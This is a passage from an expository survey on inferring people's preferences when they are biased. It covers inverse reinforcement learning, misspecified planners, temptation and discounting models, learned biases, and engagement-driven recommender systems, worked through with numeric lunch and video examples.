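| both values twice as high | 0.4 | 3 | −7 | 5 |
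| affective influence only when rested | 1.3 | 0 | 8 | −10 |

Doubling h doesn't distort the estimate of U, but misplacing the zero point of h does. An analyst who assumes that a rested person feels no craving concludes that the salad is better by 5 units instead of 7. Observing more lunches of the same kind won't correct this error, and neither will adding days when the person is moderately tired. If the log odds on those days are 1, the analyst will estimate h as 0.6 instead of its true value of 0.8, and the model will still fit the data.

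The assumption in the last row reverses the conclusion. It implies that Ruth's choices when rested come from an emotional attachment to self-denial, and that she sees clearly only when she is too tired to keep it up. An observer can rule this out by assuming that the cake is the more tempting dish, that tiredness raises h, and that h is never negative. The salad's U must then be at least 5 units higher than the cake's, even if the observer knows nothing else about h. These assumptions are mild, but the observer can't infer them from Ruth's choices alone.

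To get from "at least 5" to 7, he needs evidence about h or M. He could look for a condition in which both dishes tempt Ruth equally, because the log odds would then equal the difference in U. Photographs nearly removed the gap between the urges for cake and fruit in Shiv and Fedorikhin's experiment. With equal temptation, Ruth would choose the cake about 9 times in 10,000 if the difference in U is −7, and about 67 times in 10,000 if it is −5. Enough choices could therefore distinguish between the two estimates, provided the photographs change only the temptation.

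### What choices leave open

Suppose the observer has done all this and knows that the cake differs from the salad by −7 in U and by 10 in M. He still has to decide whether the cake is worse for Ruth, and by how much. If her well-being includes all of U and a share w of M, the cake differs from the salad by −7 + 10w in well-being. If w is 0, her well-being is her deliberative utility and the cake is worse by 7. If half of what draws her to the cake is comfort that really is good for her, w is 0.5 and the cake is worse by 2. If w is above 0.7, the cake is better for her than the salad.

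The formula for Ruth's choices contains h but not w, so two observers could agree about every lunch she has eaten or ever will eat, in every condition, and still disagree about w. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* similarly distinguishes between attributing goals to people in order to predict what they will do and attributing preferences to them in order to satisfy those preferences. A description that works for prediction may not work for satisfying preferences.

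Asking Ruth how she feels could give the observer evidence about w that her lunches don't provide. But her answers are behaviour too, so the theorem also applies to them. A planner that makes her say she is comfortable, whatever she feels, would fit her answers perfectly. Nobody has a reason to believe in such a planner, but the observer still has to assume that Ruth means what she says, because they can't observe it.

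### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

The observer who got the zero point of h wrong misjudged the salad by 2 units but still ranked it first. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, examine how large such errors can become. Their measure of distance between two reward functions runs from 0, when the two rank all ways of behaving in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. They consider 0.5 very large, since two reward functions that far apart are almost unrelated.

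*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) established that, in the noisy-choice model, an observer who assumes the wrong amount of noise misjudges every gap by the same factor but still gets the ranking right. This is true when noise is the only thing that separates Ruth from a rational chooser, but it can fail once the planner includes a bias of fixed size. Suppose tiredness adds two units to the pull of the cake, and she chooses it over the salad with log odds of 1. If the noise is actually 1, the salad is better by one unit. An observer who accounts for the tiredness but assumes a noise of 3 will conclude that the cake is better by one unit.

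Errors about how people discount the future can be much worse. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor differs from the true one at all, nothing guarantees that the inferred reward function lies within 0.5 of the true one, because very different streams of reward can produce the same behaviour. Suppose Ruth gives the afternoon a weight of 0.91 relative to lunch, while a program assumes 0.90. She takes salad over cake 73% of the time, so with a noise of one, the cake must be worse than the salad by 1 overall. One reward function that fits gives the cake a reward of −181 at lunch and 200 in the afternoon, because 0.90 × 200 − 181 = −1. At her actual weight, the same rewards give 0.91 × 200 − 181 = +1. A program that later corrected its 0.01 error in the weight but kept these rewards would order her the cake.

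Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about what a person's actions lead to. They also show that a planner that is wrong in some unspecified way, but always predicts nearly the right behaviour, can lead to a reward function that is almost the opposite of the true one. Ruth takes the salad 50.5% of the time if it is better by 0.02 units and 49.5% of the time if the cake is better by the same amount, so a planner that is off by one percentage point can reverse the ranking.

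These results describe the worst case. Reversing a near-tie does Ruth very little harm, but Skalse and Abate's measure ignores the size of the stakes and counts it as a complete reversal. The example with the discount factor needs huge rewards that almost cancel out, which an observer could rule out. Skalse and Abate suggest such restrictions themselves, but warn that they must not exclude the true reward function. They conclude that people should use inverse reinforcement learning cautiously when the aim is to find out what someone wants. The theorems don't establish how often real estimates go badly wrong. The natural remedy is to assume or learn a better planner, which is the aim of algorithms with an explicit model of the bias.

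### Testing for a bias by intervening

An observer might also learn more by interfering than by watching. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly picks from several options, each of which succeeds with a fixed probability that she has to discover. The options could be dishes that sometimes turn out well and sometimes don't. At each turn she draws a plausible success rate for every option from her current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw, a method called *Thompson sampling*. The observer sees her picks but not the outcomes, and wants to know whether she perceives the outcomes correctly.

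Suppose she recognises 75% of good lunches as good and mistakes 15% of bad ones for good. A dish that is good 60% of the time will seem good to her 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 51% of the time. She will make the same picks with the same probabilities as an unbiased person in a canteen where that dish really is good 51% of the time and the other dishes' rates are adjusted in the same way. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method based on picks alone can tell these two people apart better than guessing, however long the record. In simulations, their statistical classifiers were right 50% of the time.

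The proof depends on the observer not knowing about the canteen. When Biechy and colleagues let a simulated observer see the outcomes, it learned which user was biased. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is stronger in this respect, because it holds even for an observer who knows everything about Ruth's surroundings.

The proposed intervention targets *confirmation bias*, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. In the model, the more confident a user is in an option, the more likely she is to perceive its failures as successes. She can get stuck with a poor option permanently, and in one simulation biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones after 1,000 rounds. To detect the bias, the observer makes a trusted option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user soon gives up on it, while a biased one keeps choosing it.

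Biechy and colleagues tested two versions on simulated users. In one, the observer makes the option fail and also forces the user to keep picking it. In the other, the observer makes the option fail only when the user picks it herself.

| | Picks forced | Picks free |
|---|---|---|
| rounds needed for 95% accuracy | 16 | 27 |
| failures an unbiased user suffers | 16.1 | 9.6 |

The theory guarantees success with forced picks only after 260 rounds, so the test did far better than guaranteed. A small language model in the observer's role did worse, with 68% accuracy after 256 rounds of forced picks and 55% with free picks.

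The impossibility result still holds, because the intervention addresses a different bias. The proof is about a user who misperceives outcomes at a fixed rate, whatever she believes. If such a user never mistakes a failure for a success, forcing failures does not distinguish her from an unbiased user, since both recognise every failure. For confirmation bias, nobody has shown that observing without intervening is insufficient, and Biechy and colleagues leave that question open.

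They ran no experiments with people. They accept that 16 failures in a row would frustrate users or drive them away, and they think systems should be strictly prohibited from fabricating outcomes. They note that identifying a bias doesn't by itself make anyone better off. Every user in their model wants successes, so the test can detect only a mistaken belief about which option succeeds. Ruth already knows how good the cake is, so serving her 16 bad slices would not show whether her craving for a good one should count.

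## Inferring preferences with an explicit model of the bias

An observer can study Ruth's preferences and her biases together if he writes down which biases he considers possible. He lists pairs of a reward function R and a planner p, gives each pair a probability before he sees any behaviour, and works out how likely each pair makes what she then does. Bayes' rule gives the updated probabilities:

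P(R, p | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R, p) × P(R, p),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". He divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. Since behaviour alone can't separate preferences from biases, his conclusions depend on the list and on the probabilities he starts with, but he can at least see how much.

### A purchase and a detour

Suppose the short way from Ruth's office to the canteen passes a doughnut shop, and a longer way avoids it. The observer considers two hypotheses about her.

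| Hypothesis | Buys a doughnut when she passes the shop | Takes the longer way when both are open |
|---|---|---|
| rational, prefers doughnuts | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| easily tempted, prefers salad | 0.8 | 0.7 |

He gives each a probability of 0.5. On Monday the longer way is closed, so Ruth has to pass the shop, and she buys a doughnut. The probability that she is a tempted salad-lover falls slightly, to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.9) = 0.47. On Tuesday both ways are open and she takes the longer one. The probability rises to

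(0.47 × 0.7)/(0.47 × 0.7 + 0.53 × 0.1) = 0.86.

He learns little from the purchase, because both hypotheses predict it, but the detour is seven times as likely if she is avoiding temptation. An observer who assumed she was rational would expect a salad-lover to buy a doughnut perhaps 10% of the time, and to take the longer way no more often than a doughnut-lover does. After Monday, this observer would put the probability that she prefers salad at 0.1, and Tuesday's detour wouldn't change it.

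The observer must also know which options Ruth had. If both ways had been open on Monday, walking past the shop would itself have been evidence against the tempted salad-lover, who walks past it only 30% of the time. The probability would then have been 0.23 after Monday and 0.67 after Tuesday.

Leaving out a hypothesis can cause a larger error. Ruth might prefer doughnuts and also like the longer walk. She would then buy with probability 0.9 and take the longer way with probability 0.7. If the observer starts with equal probabilities for all three hypotheses, the probability that Ruth is a tempted salad-lover is 0.44 after Tuesday instead of 0.86. To tell a tempted salad-lover from a doughnut-lover who likes the walk, he needs to see which way Ruth goes when the shop is closed. A salad-lover then has no temptation to avoid, so she and the ordinary doughnut-lover might each take the short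 way with probability 0.9, and the doughnut-lover who likes the walk with probability 0.3. If Ruth takes the short way, the probability that she is a tempted salad-lover rises to 0.65.

An observer can detect some failures by checking the predictions against the record. Suppose he goes back to his original two hypotheses, and Ruth takes the longer way on 40 days out of 100. The tempted salad-lover hypothesis predicts about 70 such detours and the other predicts about 10. Bayes' rule still favours the tempted salad-lover by about 150,000 to 1, because the other hypothesis fits even worse. If the observer looked only at the final probabilities, he would be almost certain, and he would miss that neither hypothesis predicts anything close to 40 detours. This check can't reveal a missing hypothesis like the walker, though, since she takes the longer way exactly as often as the tempted salad-lover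 does.

### Temptation, foresight and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm. Their simulated people walk around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. Each person has a utility for every restaurant, beliefs about which ones are open, some noise in her choices, and a discount rate k. She divides the utility of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, a rule that psychologists call *hyperbolic discounting*. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $100 now is worth 100 to her and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55. But $100 in 30 days is worth about 3.2 and $110 in 31 days about 3.4, so she plans to wait for the $110, then takes the $100 when day 30 arrives.

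A *naive* person doesn't foresee this change of mind, while a *sophisticated* person predicts it correctly. Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with Alice and Beth, who both prefer a vegetarian café to doughnuts. Alice, who is naive, sets off for the café by the shortest path and gives in at a doughnut shop on the way. Beth, who is sophisticated, takes a longer path that keeps her away from the shop.

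Alice's walk is informative because another branch of the same doughnut shop was closer to her starting point. Whether she wanted doughnuts or the café, she could have done better, so the observer has to explain her path by noise or by temptation. If it was temptation, the path also puts limits on her preferences. Suppose k is 1 and a doughnut is worth 10. When she sets off, the nearer branch is two steps away and the café five, so the doughnut is worth 10/3 and the café a sixth of its full utility. She heads for the café only if its utility is above 20. At the door of the farther branch, the doughnut is worth 10 and the café, now two steps away, is worth a third of its utility. She gives in only if that utility is below 30. The algorithm similarly concludes that Alice values the café more than the doughnut shop, but not too much more.

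The algorithm also allows for false beliefs. Someone who took Beth's path might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. The algorithm treats both this and temptation as possible explanations. The more likely she was to think the noodle shop was open, the more her path suggests that she likes noodles. An observer could distinguish the two explanations by finding out what she knew, for example whether she had passed the closed shop that morning.

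In another example, the same person eats doughnuts twice and goes to the café once, by the longer path. The algorithm infers with probability 0.59 that she prefers the café, and the probability is higher if very noisy choices have a lower prior probability. A version without time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the trip to the café as noise.

Evans and colleagues had no independent record of what their simulated walkers "really" wanted, only the intuition that the algorithm's inferences were sensible, so they compared the algorithm with human judges. When 120 people saw evidence that the walker preferred the café and then saw Alice's or Beth's path, they rated explanations that mentioned giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. Another 71 people, who wrote their own explanations without seeing that evidence, favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over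 temptation, as the algorithm did. For the three meals, 54% of 50 judges thought the person preferred the café.

That last figure is weaker evidence for the algorithm than it seems, because with 50 judges, 54% is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. It is also the share of judges who reached a conclusion, while 0.59 is the confidence of a single reasoner, so the two could be close by coincidence. The better evidence is that people spontaneously offered the same kinds of explanation. But the judges and the algorithm could be making the same mistake, and Evans and colleagues say that finding a standard other than human judgement is a priority for further work.

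### Recovering two reward functions

In models of hyperbolic discounting, a person has one set of tastes and a distorted view of time. In *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, Peysakhovich (2019) instead models a person with two reward functions, r₁ for a fast, automatic System 1 and r₂ for a slow, deliberate System 2. The lunch formula describes a single choice in this model if r₂ replaces U, r₁ replaces M and ψ replaces h.

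In Peysakhovich's example, a dieter chooses between a doughnut (r₁ = 1, r₂ = −1) and a kale smoothie (r₁ = 0, r₂ = 1). She takes the smoothie if ψ is at most 2. When she orders for later, both rewards shrink, but r₁ shrinks faster. His simulations multiply r₁ by 0.6 and r₂ by 0.99 for each step of delay, and set ψ to 5. With these values, if both snacks are equally far away, she wants the doughnut when they are at most one step away and the smoothie when they are two or more.

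On a grid, the observer must also decide how to add up the effort of restraint along a path. In the naive version of the model, each step away from the doughnut takes as much effort as it would if she were going to follow her impulses from then on. Restraint therefore takes effort for as long as the doughnut is within reach, so she keeps well away from it. In the sophisticated version, the effort takes account of the restraint she will show later, and she passes one step away from the doughnut. Peysakhovich considers it an open question which version describes people better, but anyone could test this by measuring how far from the doughnut people walk.

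To test whether an observer could infer the walker's preferences from her route, he simulated 50 slightly noisy walks from starting points around the grid and looked for the rewards that made them most likely. A standard algorithm that assumes a rational walker inferred that she likes doughnuts, because she eats one whenever she starts close enough. A program relying on this estimate would give her a doughnut when she would be better off with nothing. When the algorithm used the correct two-system model, it correctly inferred that only System 1 likes doughnuts.

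Using the wrong two-system model gave mixed results. The sophisticated model ranked the snacks correctly when the walker was naive, but the naive model got the answer wrong when she was sophisticated. So choosing the right general kind of bias isn't always enough. The algorithm also knew the true discount rates, which an observer of real people would have to estimate, and Skalse and Abate's results suggest that errors in those estimates could matter a great deal. Walks from many starting points help considerably in telling the two reward functions apart because they show what she does both near the doughnut and far from it, so someone who saw her only at the counter would have much less evidence.

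Peysakhovich explicitly treats r₂ as the person's true utility. This assumption makes his conclusions about welfare unambiguous, but we can't infer it from the walks, just as we couldn't infer from Ruth's lunches how much of her craving should count towards her well-being.

According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell gave two purposes for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000: to model how people and animals learn, and to build programs that perform well at a task. Neither purpose requires the inferred reward to measure what is good for anyone.

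### Learning the bias from data

An observer who assumes the wrong bias can reach absurd conclusions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, by Rohin Shah and colleagues, gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after many late nights. If a program attributes his behaviour to a strong preference for immediate rewards, when in fact he underestimated the work, it may infer that he enjoys writing at night, and might delete the draft so that he can enjoy writing it again.

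Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a bias in advance by training a neural network to imitate the person's planner. They still had to assume that the person plans the same way in similar situations, so that what the network learns in one applies in another. They then tried two further assumptions separately. In one version, the observer knows what the person wants in some tasks, learns the planner from those, and uses it to infer what she wants in the rest. Kőszegi and Rabin use the same strategy with their coin bets. In the other version, the observer knows none of the rewards but assumes the person is close to rational. They first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted it and the estimated rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

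Shah and colleagues tested the idea on 12 kinds of simulated person, who moved around grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Some were short-sighted, some overconfident, and some hyperbolic discounters, and half also made random errors. They measured how much reward a program would earn by acting on its estimate, as a share of the most it could have earned.

| How the network modelled the person | Average share of the maximum reward |
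|---|---|
| assumed to be perfectly rational | 67% |
| assumed to be noisily rational | 80% |
| planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| planner learned from a near-rational starting point | about 86% |
| planner learned without that starting point | close to zero |

Learning the bias worked better than assuming there was none, but the neural network planned imperfectly. For a perfectly rational person, an exact planning method recovered 98% of the maximum reward, while the learned planners recovered only 86 or 87%. The exact method also did well for most of the biased people who made no random errors, because they usually ended up at the best square and the method could infer which square that was. It did badly for some of the people who made random errors, recovering only 9% of the maximum reward for a person whose only flaw was noise. Shah and colleagues concluded that,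 for now, an observer needs a compromise between learning biases freely and building in known ones.

The last row of the table is what we would expect from the impossibility result when the algorithm has no information that the person is roughly competent.

Checking only a method's predictions can miss a poor estimate of the person's preferences. When the simulated person was rational, one version without the near-rational starting point predicted 72% of her moves on new grids, more than any other method, but a program acting on its estimate earned only about 3% of the maximum. The exact method predicted 26% of her moves, and a program acting on its estimate earned 98% of the maximum. Predictive accuracy is a rough measure here, because several moves are often equally good.

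### When a bias is informative

Biases can also help the observer. Suppose he knows everything about Ruth's lunch except whether the cake gives her 10 units of pleasure or only 4. As before, the salad brings 10 units of benefit in the afternoon, and the cake 7 units of harm. A rational Ruth takes the salad in either case, so he can't learn from her choice how much she enjoys cake. Now suppose she gives the afternoon half weight. At noon the salad is worth 5 to her, and the cake is worth 6.5 if the pleasure is 10 and 0.5 if it is 4. She takes the cake only if the pleasure is 10, so an observer who knows about her bias can tell from a single lunch how much she enjoys it. If he assumed that she was rational and saw her take the cake, he would conclude that it was the better lunch, even though the salad is better for her in either case.

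Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, show that this can happen quite generally. They measure how informative behaviour is by *mutual information*, the average amount by which observing the behaviour reduces uncertainty about the reward function. They prove that in some problems a rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about her reward function, but would identify it completely if she had a suitable bias. Random errors can also help, because their frequency shows how much the options differ in value.

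The effect also appears in a driving simulation, in which a car merges into traffic and an observer must infer which of four reward functions the driver has. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges much the same way under all four. One who plans three or five steps ahead swerves off the road to overtake if she cares enough about speed, and merges otherwise. The observer starts by giving each reward function a probability of 25%. After watching a driver who plans three steps ahead, he gives the right one about 50% on average (geometric mean), compared with 44% for five steps and still 25% for seven. Chan and colleagues tried eight departures from perfect rationality in small random problems, and seven of them improved inference at some strength.

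These gains require the observer to know the bias. When he assumed noisy rationality and the person had some other bias, his estimate was sometimes worse than if he had ignored her behaviour. Getting the type of bias right but its strength wrong was often good enough, and so was confusing one form of short-sightedness with another. Skalse and Abate proved that a small error about discounting can ruin the estimate, but their worst case needs huge rewards that almost cancel out, while the random problems allowed only 64 reward functions (three rewards with four possible values each). The observer's limited list of possible preferences protected him from errors about how she planned. He would lose that protection if he allowed any preferences, and the list would mislead him if it left out the true ones.

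Chan and colleagues simulated people because testing an inference on a real person would require knowing her reward function. Learning that function from what she does or says would require the same assumptions about her biases as the inference itself. If those assumptions were wrong, the test would make the mistaken inference look correct. For future work, they suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that robots can learn more from them.

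### Holding part of the problem fixed

More recent work often gets further by assuming that one half of the problem is known. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the observer knows the reward function, and infers what the person fails to notice. In its simplest simulation, a driver gains 100 points for reaching her goal, and loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. On ice, the car slips sideways 40% of the time. If she drives over ice next to parked cars, the observer can infer that she overlooked the ice, because he knows that she wants to avoid a crash. An observer who didn't know her rewards and assumed that she saw everything might infer instead that she doesn't mind crashing.

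Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 such drivers, with different tendencies to notice or ignore each kind of object. Using 125 drives per driver, they could estimate the tendency to ignore cones fairly accurately, but their estimates for parked cars were less accurate. In their model, people weigh the effort of attending to an object against how much it matters for their plans. A parked car matters so much that most drivers attend to it whatever their tendency, so the tendency has little effect on how they drive. Dangerous biases may therefore be the hardest to detect. The method later worked on scenarios from recordings of real traffic, but trained programs did the driving there too.

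In the lunch example, the observer doesn't know the reward function, but he may be able to hold it constant while changing something else. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses two sets of demonstrations, one given without guidance and one given after people are told to attend to features they had neglected. The algorithm lets people's attention differ between the two sets but assumes that they want the same thing in both. The canteen could do something similar by asking Ruth to think about the afternoon before she orders. If she then switched from cake to salad, the observer would attribute her earlier choice to inattention. He would be wrong if she switched because the reminder made her feel guilty, and he couldn't tell that from the two sets of orders.

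*More Than Irrational* (2025) describes an algorithm that estimates how quickly a person's memory fades and tracks what she currently believes, and tests it in a simulated T-shaped maze. If someone takes the wrong turning because she has forgotten a sign, she should do so more often the longer ago she saw it. If she likes that turning, the delay should make no difference. An assistant that can distinguish the two cases can remind her of the sign if she has forgotten it and leave her alone if she likes the turning.

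An observer who doubts he can describe the bias at all could assume only that it doesn't make people's choices too much worse. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes this approach with several people of differing skill. For each person, the observer sets an upper limit on how far her behaviour falls short of the best possible, and keeps every reward function consistent with all the limits. Suppose Ruth and a colleague have the same preferences. Ruth takes the cake, and the observer assumes her choice is at most 4 units worse than the best option. Her colleague takes the salad, and the observer assumes a limit of 1 unit for her. The salad can then be at most 4 units better than the cake, and the cake at most 1 unit better than the salad.

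This range reflects the observer's uncertainty, but it depends entirely on his limits. If the salad is 7 units better, as it was for Ruth's deliberative utility, the range excludes the truth, and he can't tell that from these two lunches. He would detect an error only if his limits contradicted each other, so that no reward function satisfied them all. Horter and colleagues also avoid modelling the bias in detail. They propose assuming a lower rationality parameter for human judgements that a bias has probably distorted. This gives those judgements less weight, but they still shift the estimate in the wrong direction.

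### A test on people

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, fitted a model of limited foresight to real people's behavior in two tasks. In one, 52 participants crossed a simulated road full of traffic, and in the other, 47 overtook cars on a simulated highway. The model assumes that each reward counts the same however far ahead a person plans, but that how far ahead she plans depends on the situation. The method trains a separate planner for each of four depths, then estimates which best fits what people do in each situation.

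On road layouts and traffic patterns that were new to the model, its most probable action matched the participant's 65% of the time in the crossing task and 72% in the overtaking task. A standard method that assumes unlimited foresight matched 55% and 63% of the time. The estimated planning depth was also related to participants' answers to questionnaires about anxiety and impulsivity. This is useful evidence about the planner, because there might have been no such relationship.

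Predictive accuracy is weaker evidence about the rewards, since in some of the simulations by Shah and colleagues the predictions were good but the inferred goals were badly wrong. Participants had an official score, which in the crossing task rewarded progress and penalised collisions. The inferred rewards could be checked against this score, though a mismatch could also mean that participants cared about something else, such as finishing quickly.

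### Someone who is still learning

So far, we have assumed that each person's tastes and mistakes follow a fixed rule, but someone new to a canteen is still finding out what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer who sees what such a person chooses but not how much she enjoys it. How much the observer can infer about her preferences depends on the way she learns them.

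Suppose the observer assumes only that she gets better with practice, so that her average loss per meal, compared with always having had the best dish, shrinks towards zero. Computer scientists call such a person a *no-regret* learner. The observer can then recommend whatever she ate last time. If enjoyment runs from 0 to 1, his recommendations lose at most 1 unit more in total than her own choices did. But he can't learn how she ranks the other dishes. If she takes the salad every day from the start, she might like everything equally or hate everything else. No method can distinguish these cases, so he won't know what to recommend when the salad runs out.

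The observer can learn more if Ruth's choices follow the exponential rule, based on estimates of her own enjoyment that become accurate over time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that he can count how often she has taken each dish and convert the shares into values by taking logarithms. Suppose the salad is better for Ruth by 1 unit and the noise is 1, but for the first 20 lunches she thinks salad and cake are equally good. After 100 lunches she will typically have taken the salad about 68% of the time, and the observer will estimate a difference of 0.78. After 1,000 lunches the estimate will be 0.98. He doesn't have to work out when she stopped learning, because the early lunches make up a smaller and smaller share of the total.

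As in the work by Chan and colleagues, the preferences of a person who keeps making small mistakes are easier to infer than those of a person who settles on the best dish. But the guarantee weakens when some dishes are rarely chosen. If Ruth takes the soup once in 200 lunches, one more bowl would double its share and noticeably change its estimated value. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also leave open whether similar guarantees hold for some other measures of error, and for learners with more human limitations.

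The most demanding assumption is that Ruth's estimates end up right. A person with strong confirmation bias, like some of the simulated users in the study by Biechy and colleagues, may settle on a poor option and never discover the better one. Her choices eventually become as steady as those of someone who has learned well, so the observer can't tell the two apart just by waiting. He could instead offer Ruth a free taste of a dish she gave up on months ago and see whether her orders change.

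## What machines learn from clicks and ratings

Companies already infer preferences from the behaviour of millions of people, usually with simpler assumptions about bias than the methods above make. A *recommender system* predicts how each user will respond to the available posts or videos and shows her those with the best predicted responses. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of *engagement*, such as replying to a post or lingering on it for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) argue in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that this relies on revealed preference, because it treats a user's response to a post as a sign that she wants to see it. Developers of language models instead ask paid raters which of two answers is better, and train the model to give answers like the preferred ones.

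### When longer sessions mean less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a video or social media platform to a party host who sees a guest finish the potato chips and refills the bowl. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away. In the paper's model, the people who run the platform want only to benefit its users but can observe only how long each session lasts.

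Suppose Ruth watches short videos after lunch. While she is interested, each video is worth 4 units on average to her deliberative system, and the time it takes would be worth 1 unit if she spent it on something else. After each video, she is still interested with probability q. The video also appeals to her affective system with probability m, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its *moreishness*. When it does, she starts the next video without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, she deliberates about whether to close the app.

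Her session therefore has two parts. She stays interested for 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and gains 4 − 1 = 3 units from each. She then gets nothing from the videos but keeps watching until one fails to hook her. This takes another m/(1 − m) videos on average, and each costs her the 1 unit she could have had elsewhere. If v is the value of a video and W the value of the time, the averages are

session length = 1/(1 − q) + m/(1 − m),

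net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − mW/(1 − m).

Greater moreishness makes the session longer and the benefit smaller. If the net benefit would be negative, Ruth's deliberative system keeps her from opening the app. The results below are for q = 0.8.

| Moreishness m | Videos per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

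An engineer who tries increasingly moreish videos will see Ruth's sessions get longer until she abruptly quits. Her sessions are longest just before she quits, when m is 15/16 and she watches 20 videos but gains nothing. If the engineer had found videos that kept her interested for longer, with q at 0.95 and m at zero, Ruth would also have watched 20 videos but gained 60 units.

More detailed records of session length don't solve the problem, because in this model swapping the values of q and m leaves the distribution of session lengths unchanged. Ruth watches 6 videos on average whether q is 0.8 and m is 0.5 or the other way round, but she gains 14 units in the first case and only 2 in the second.

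Moreishness isn't always bad, because videos that are hard to stop watching may also be better. Suppose each video is worth 4 + 0.8m. Ruth's benefit rises from 15 units at m = 0 to 16 at m = 0.5, then falls. An engineer who maximised session length would raise m to about 0.95, where her benefit is again zero.

Engagement can also mislead when nothing tempts the user. Say Ruth wants to fix her bicycle, and one good video worth 10 units would give her a net benefit of 9. A series of ten videos worth 1.5 units each would keep her on the platform ten times as long but give her a net benefit of only 5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the content that maximises engagement can be worse for the user only if it is more moreish, or if it holds her interest for longer but is worth less per item. If no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximising engagement is close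 to the best policy.

The platform's engineers need other evidence to find out which situation they are in. They could ask users how much time they want to spend and compare the answers with actual use, since the difference reflects moreishness. They could also insert a break into the feed, which gives the deliberative system a chance to take over. If many people leave at the break, they had probably already lost interest. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, the remaining users may be watching more and enjoying it less.

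This last signal depends on users foreseeing how their visits will go. If Ruth doesn't realise how long she will stay, she may keep opening the app when m is 0.95 and lose 4 units each time. Her loss would then not show up in the number of active users. Kleinberg and colleagues also treat the deliberative system's preferences as the person's real ones, so they assume the time she spends hooked is worth nothing. Someone who thinks idle amusement is good for Ruth after a bad morning would calculate her benefit differently.

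### Return visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, look at when people come back, on the theory that a useful visit gives a person a lasting reason to return, while the pull of a moreish one soon fades. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a user either comes or stays away. Here the rate at which she visits rises and falls with her past experience. Each visit raises the rate of later visits by

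a·f·exp(−ft) + b·s·exp(−st),

where t is the time since the visit. The first term is the impulsive effect, which fades at the fast rate f, and the second is the effect of the visit's usefulness, which fades at the slower rate s. The numbers a and b are the average numbers of further visits that each effect directly triggers. They depend on how well the content of the visit matched the user's impulsive tastes and her considered ones.

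Suppose f is 2 per day and s is 0.1 per day. An afternoon of celebrity gossip has a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, and an afternoon of cookery lessons has a = 0.1 and b = 0.4. Each triggers half a visit on average, so someone who only counted return visits would rate them equally, but the timing differs. Immediately afterwards, the gossip adds 0.81 visits a day to Ruth's rate and the lessons add 0.24. A week later, the gossip adds 0.005 and the lessons add 0.02.

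Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an observer can recover both sets of tastes from a user's visits and what she saw on each. A recommender could then rank content by her considered tastes alone. In their simulations, this benefited users much more than ranking by engagement did. But the simulated users behaved as the model assumes, so the simulations don't show whether real people do.

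The visits reveal a fast effect and a slow effect. Agarwal and colleagues also assume, but don't prove, that the slow one reflects what is good for the user. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) makes the similar assumption that people visit more often if past recommendations were useful enough and less often otherwise. It adds that interest declines with extended use, so a recommender that never suggests a break can wear out its users.

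The obvious problem for this approach is that someone may open an app every morning for years out of habit, and her visits would look like evidence of lasting value. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addiction of this kind.

*Digital Addiction*, by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022), provides evidence of such habits from a randomised experiment. Some people received temporary payments for using social media less, and they continued to use it less after the payments stopped. This suggests that social media use is habit-forming. If so, their visits before the experiment were partly a result of earlier use, and a model that attributes every lasting effect to usefulness would explain those visits incorrectly.

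The experiment also let people limit their own future screen time, which substantially reduced their use even though nobody made them set strict limits. Using an economic model fitted to these results, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. They also find that people pay too little attention to habit formation and are only partly aware of their self-control problems. If so, many users, unlike the fully sophisticated user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, will stay on a platform after it stops benefiting them.

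The fall in use is direct evidence that many people wanted to constrain their later choices. The 31% figure is less direct because it depends on defining excessive use as use beyond what people would choose with their long-run preferences. Someone who doubts that plans made in advance are better than choices made on the day could accept all the measurements but object to the word "problems".

### Asking users what they want

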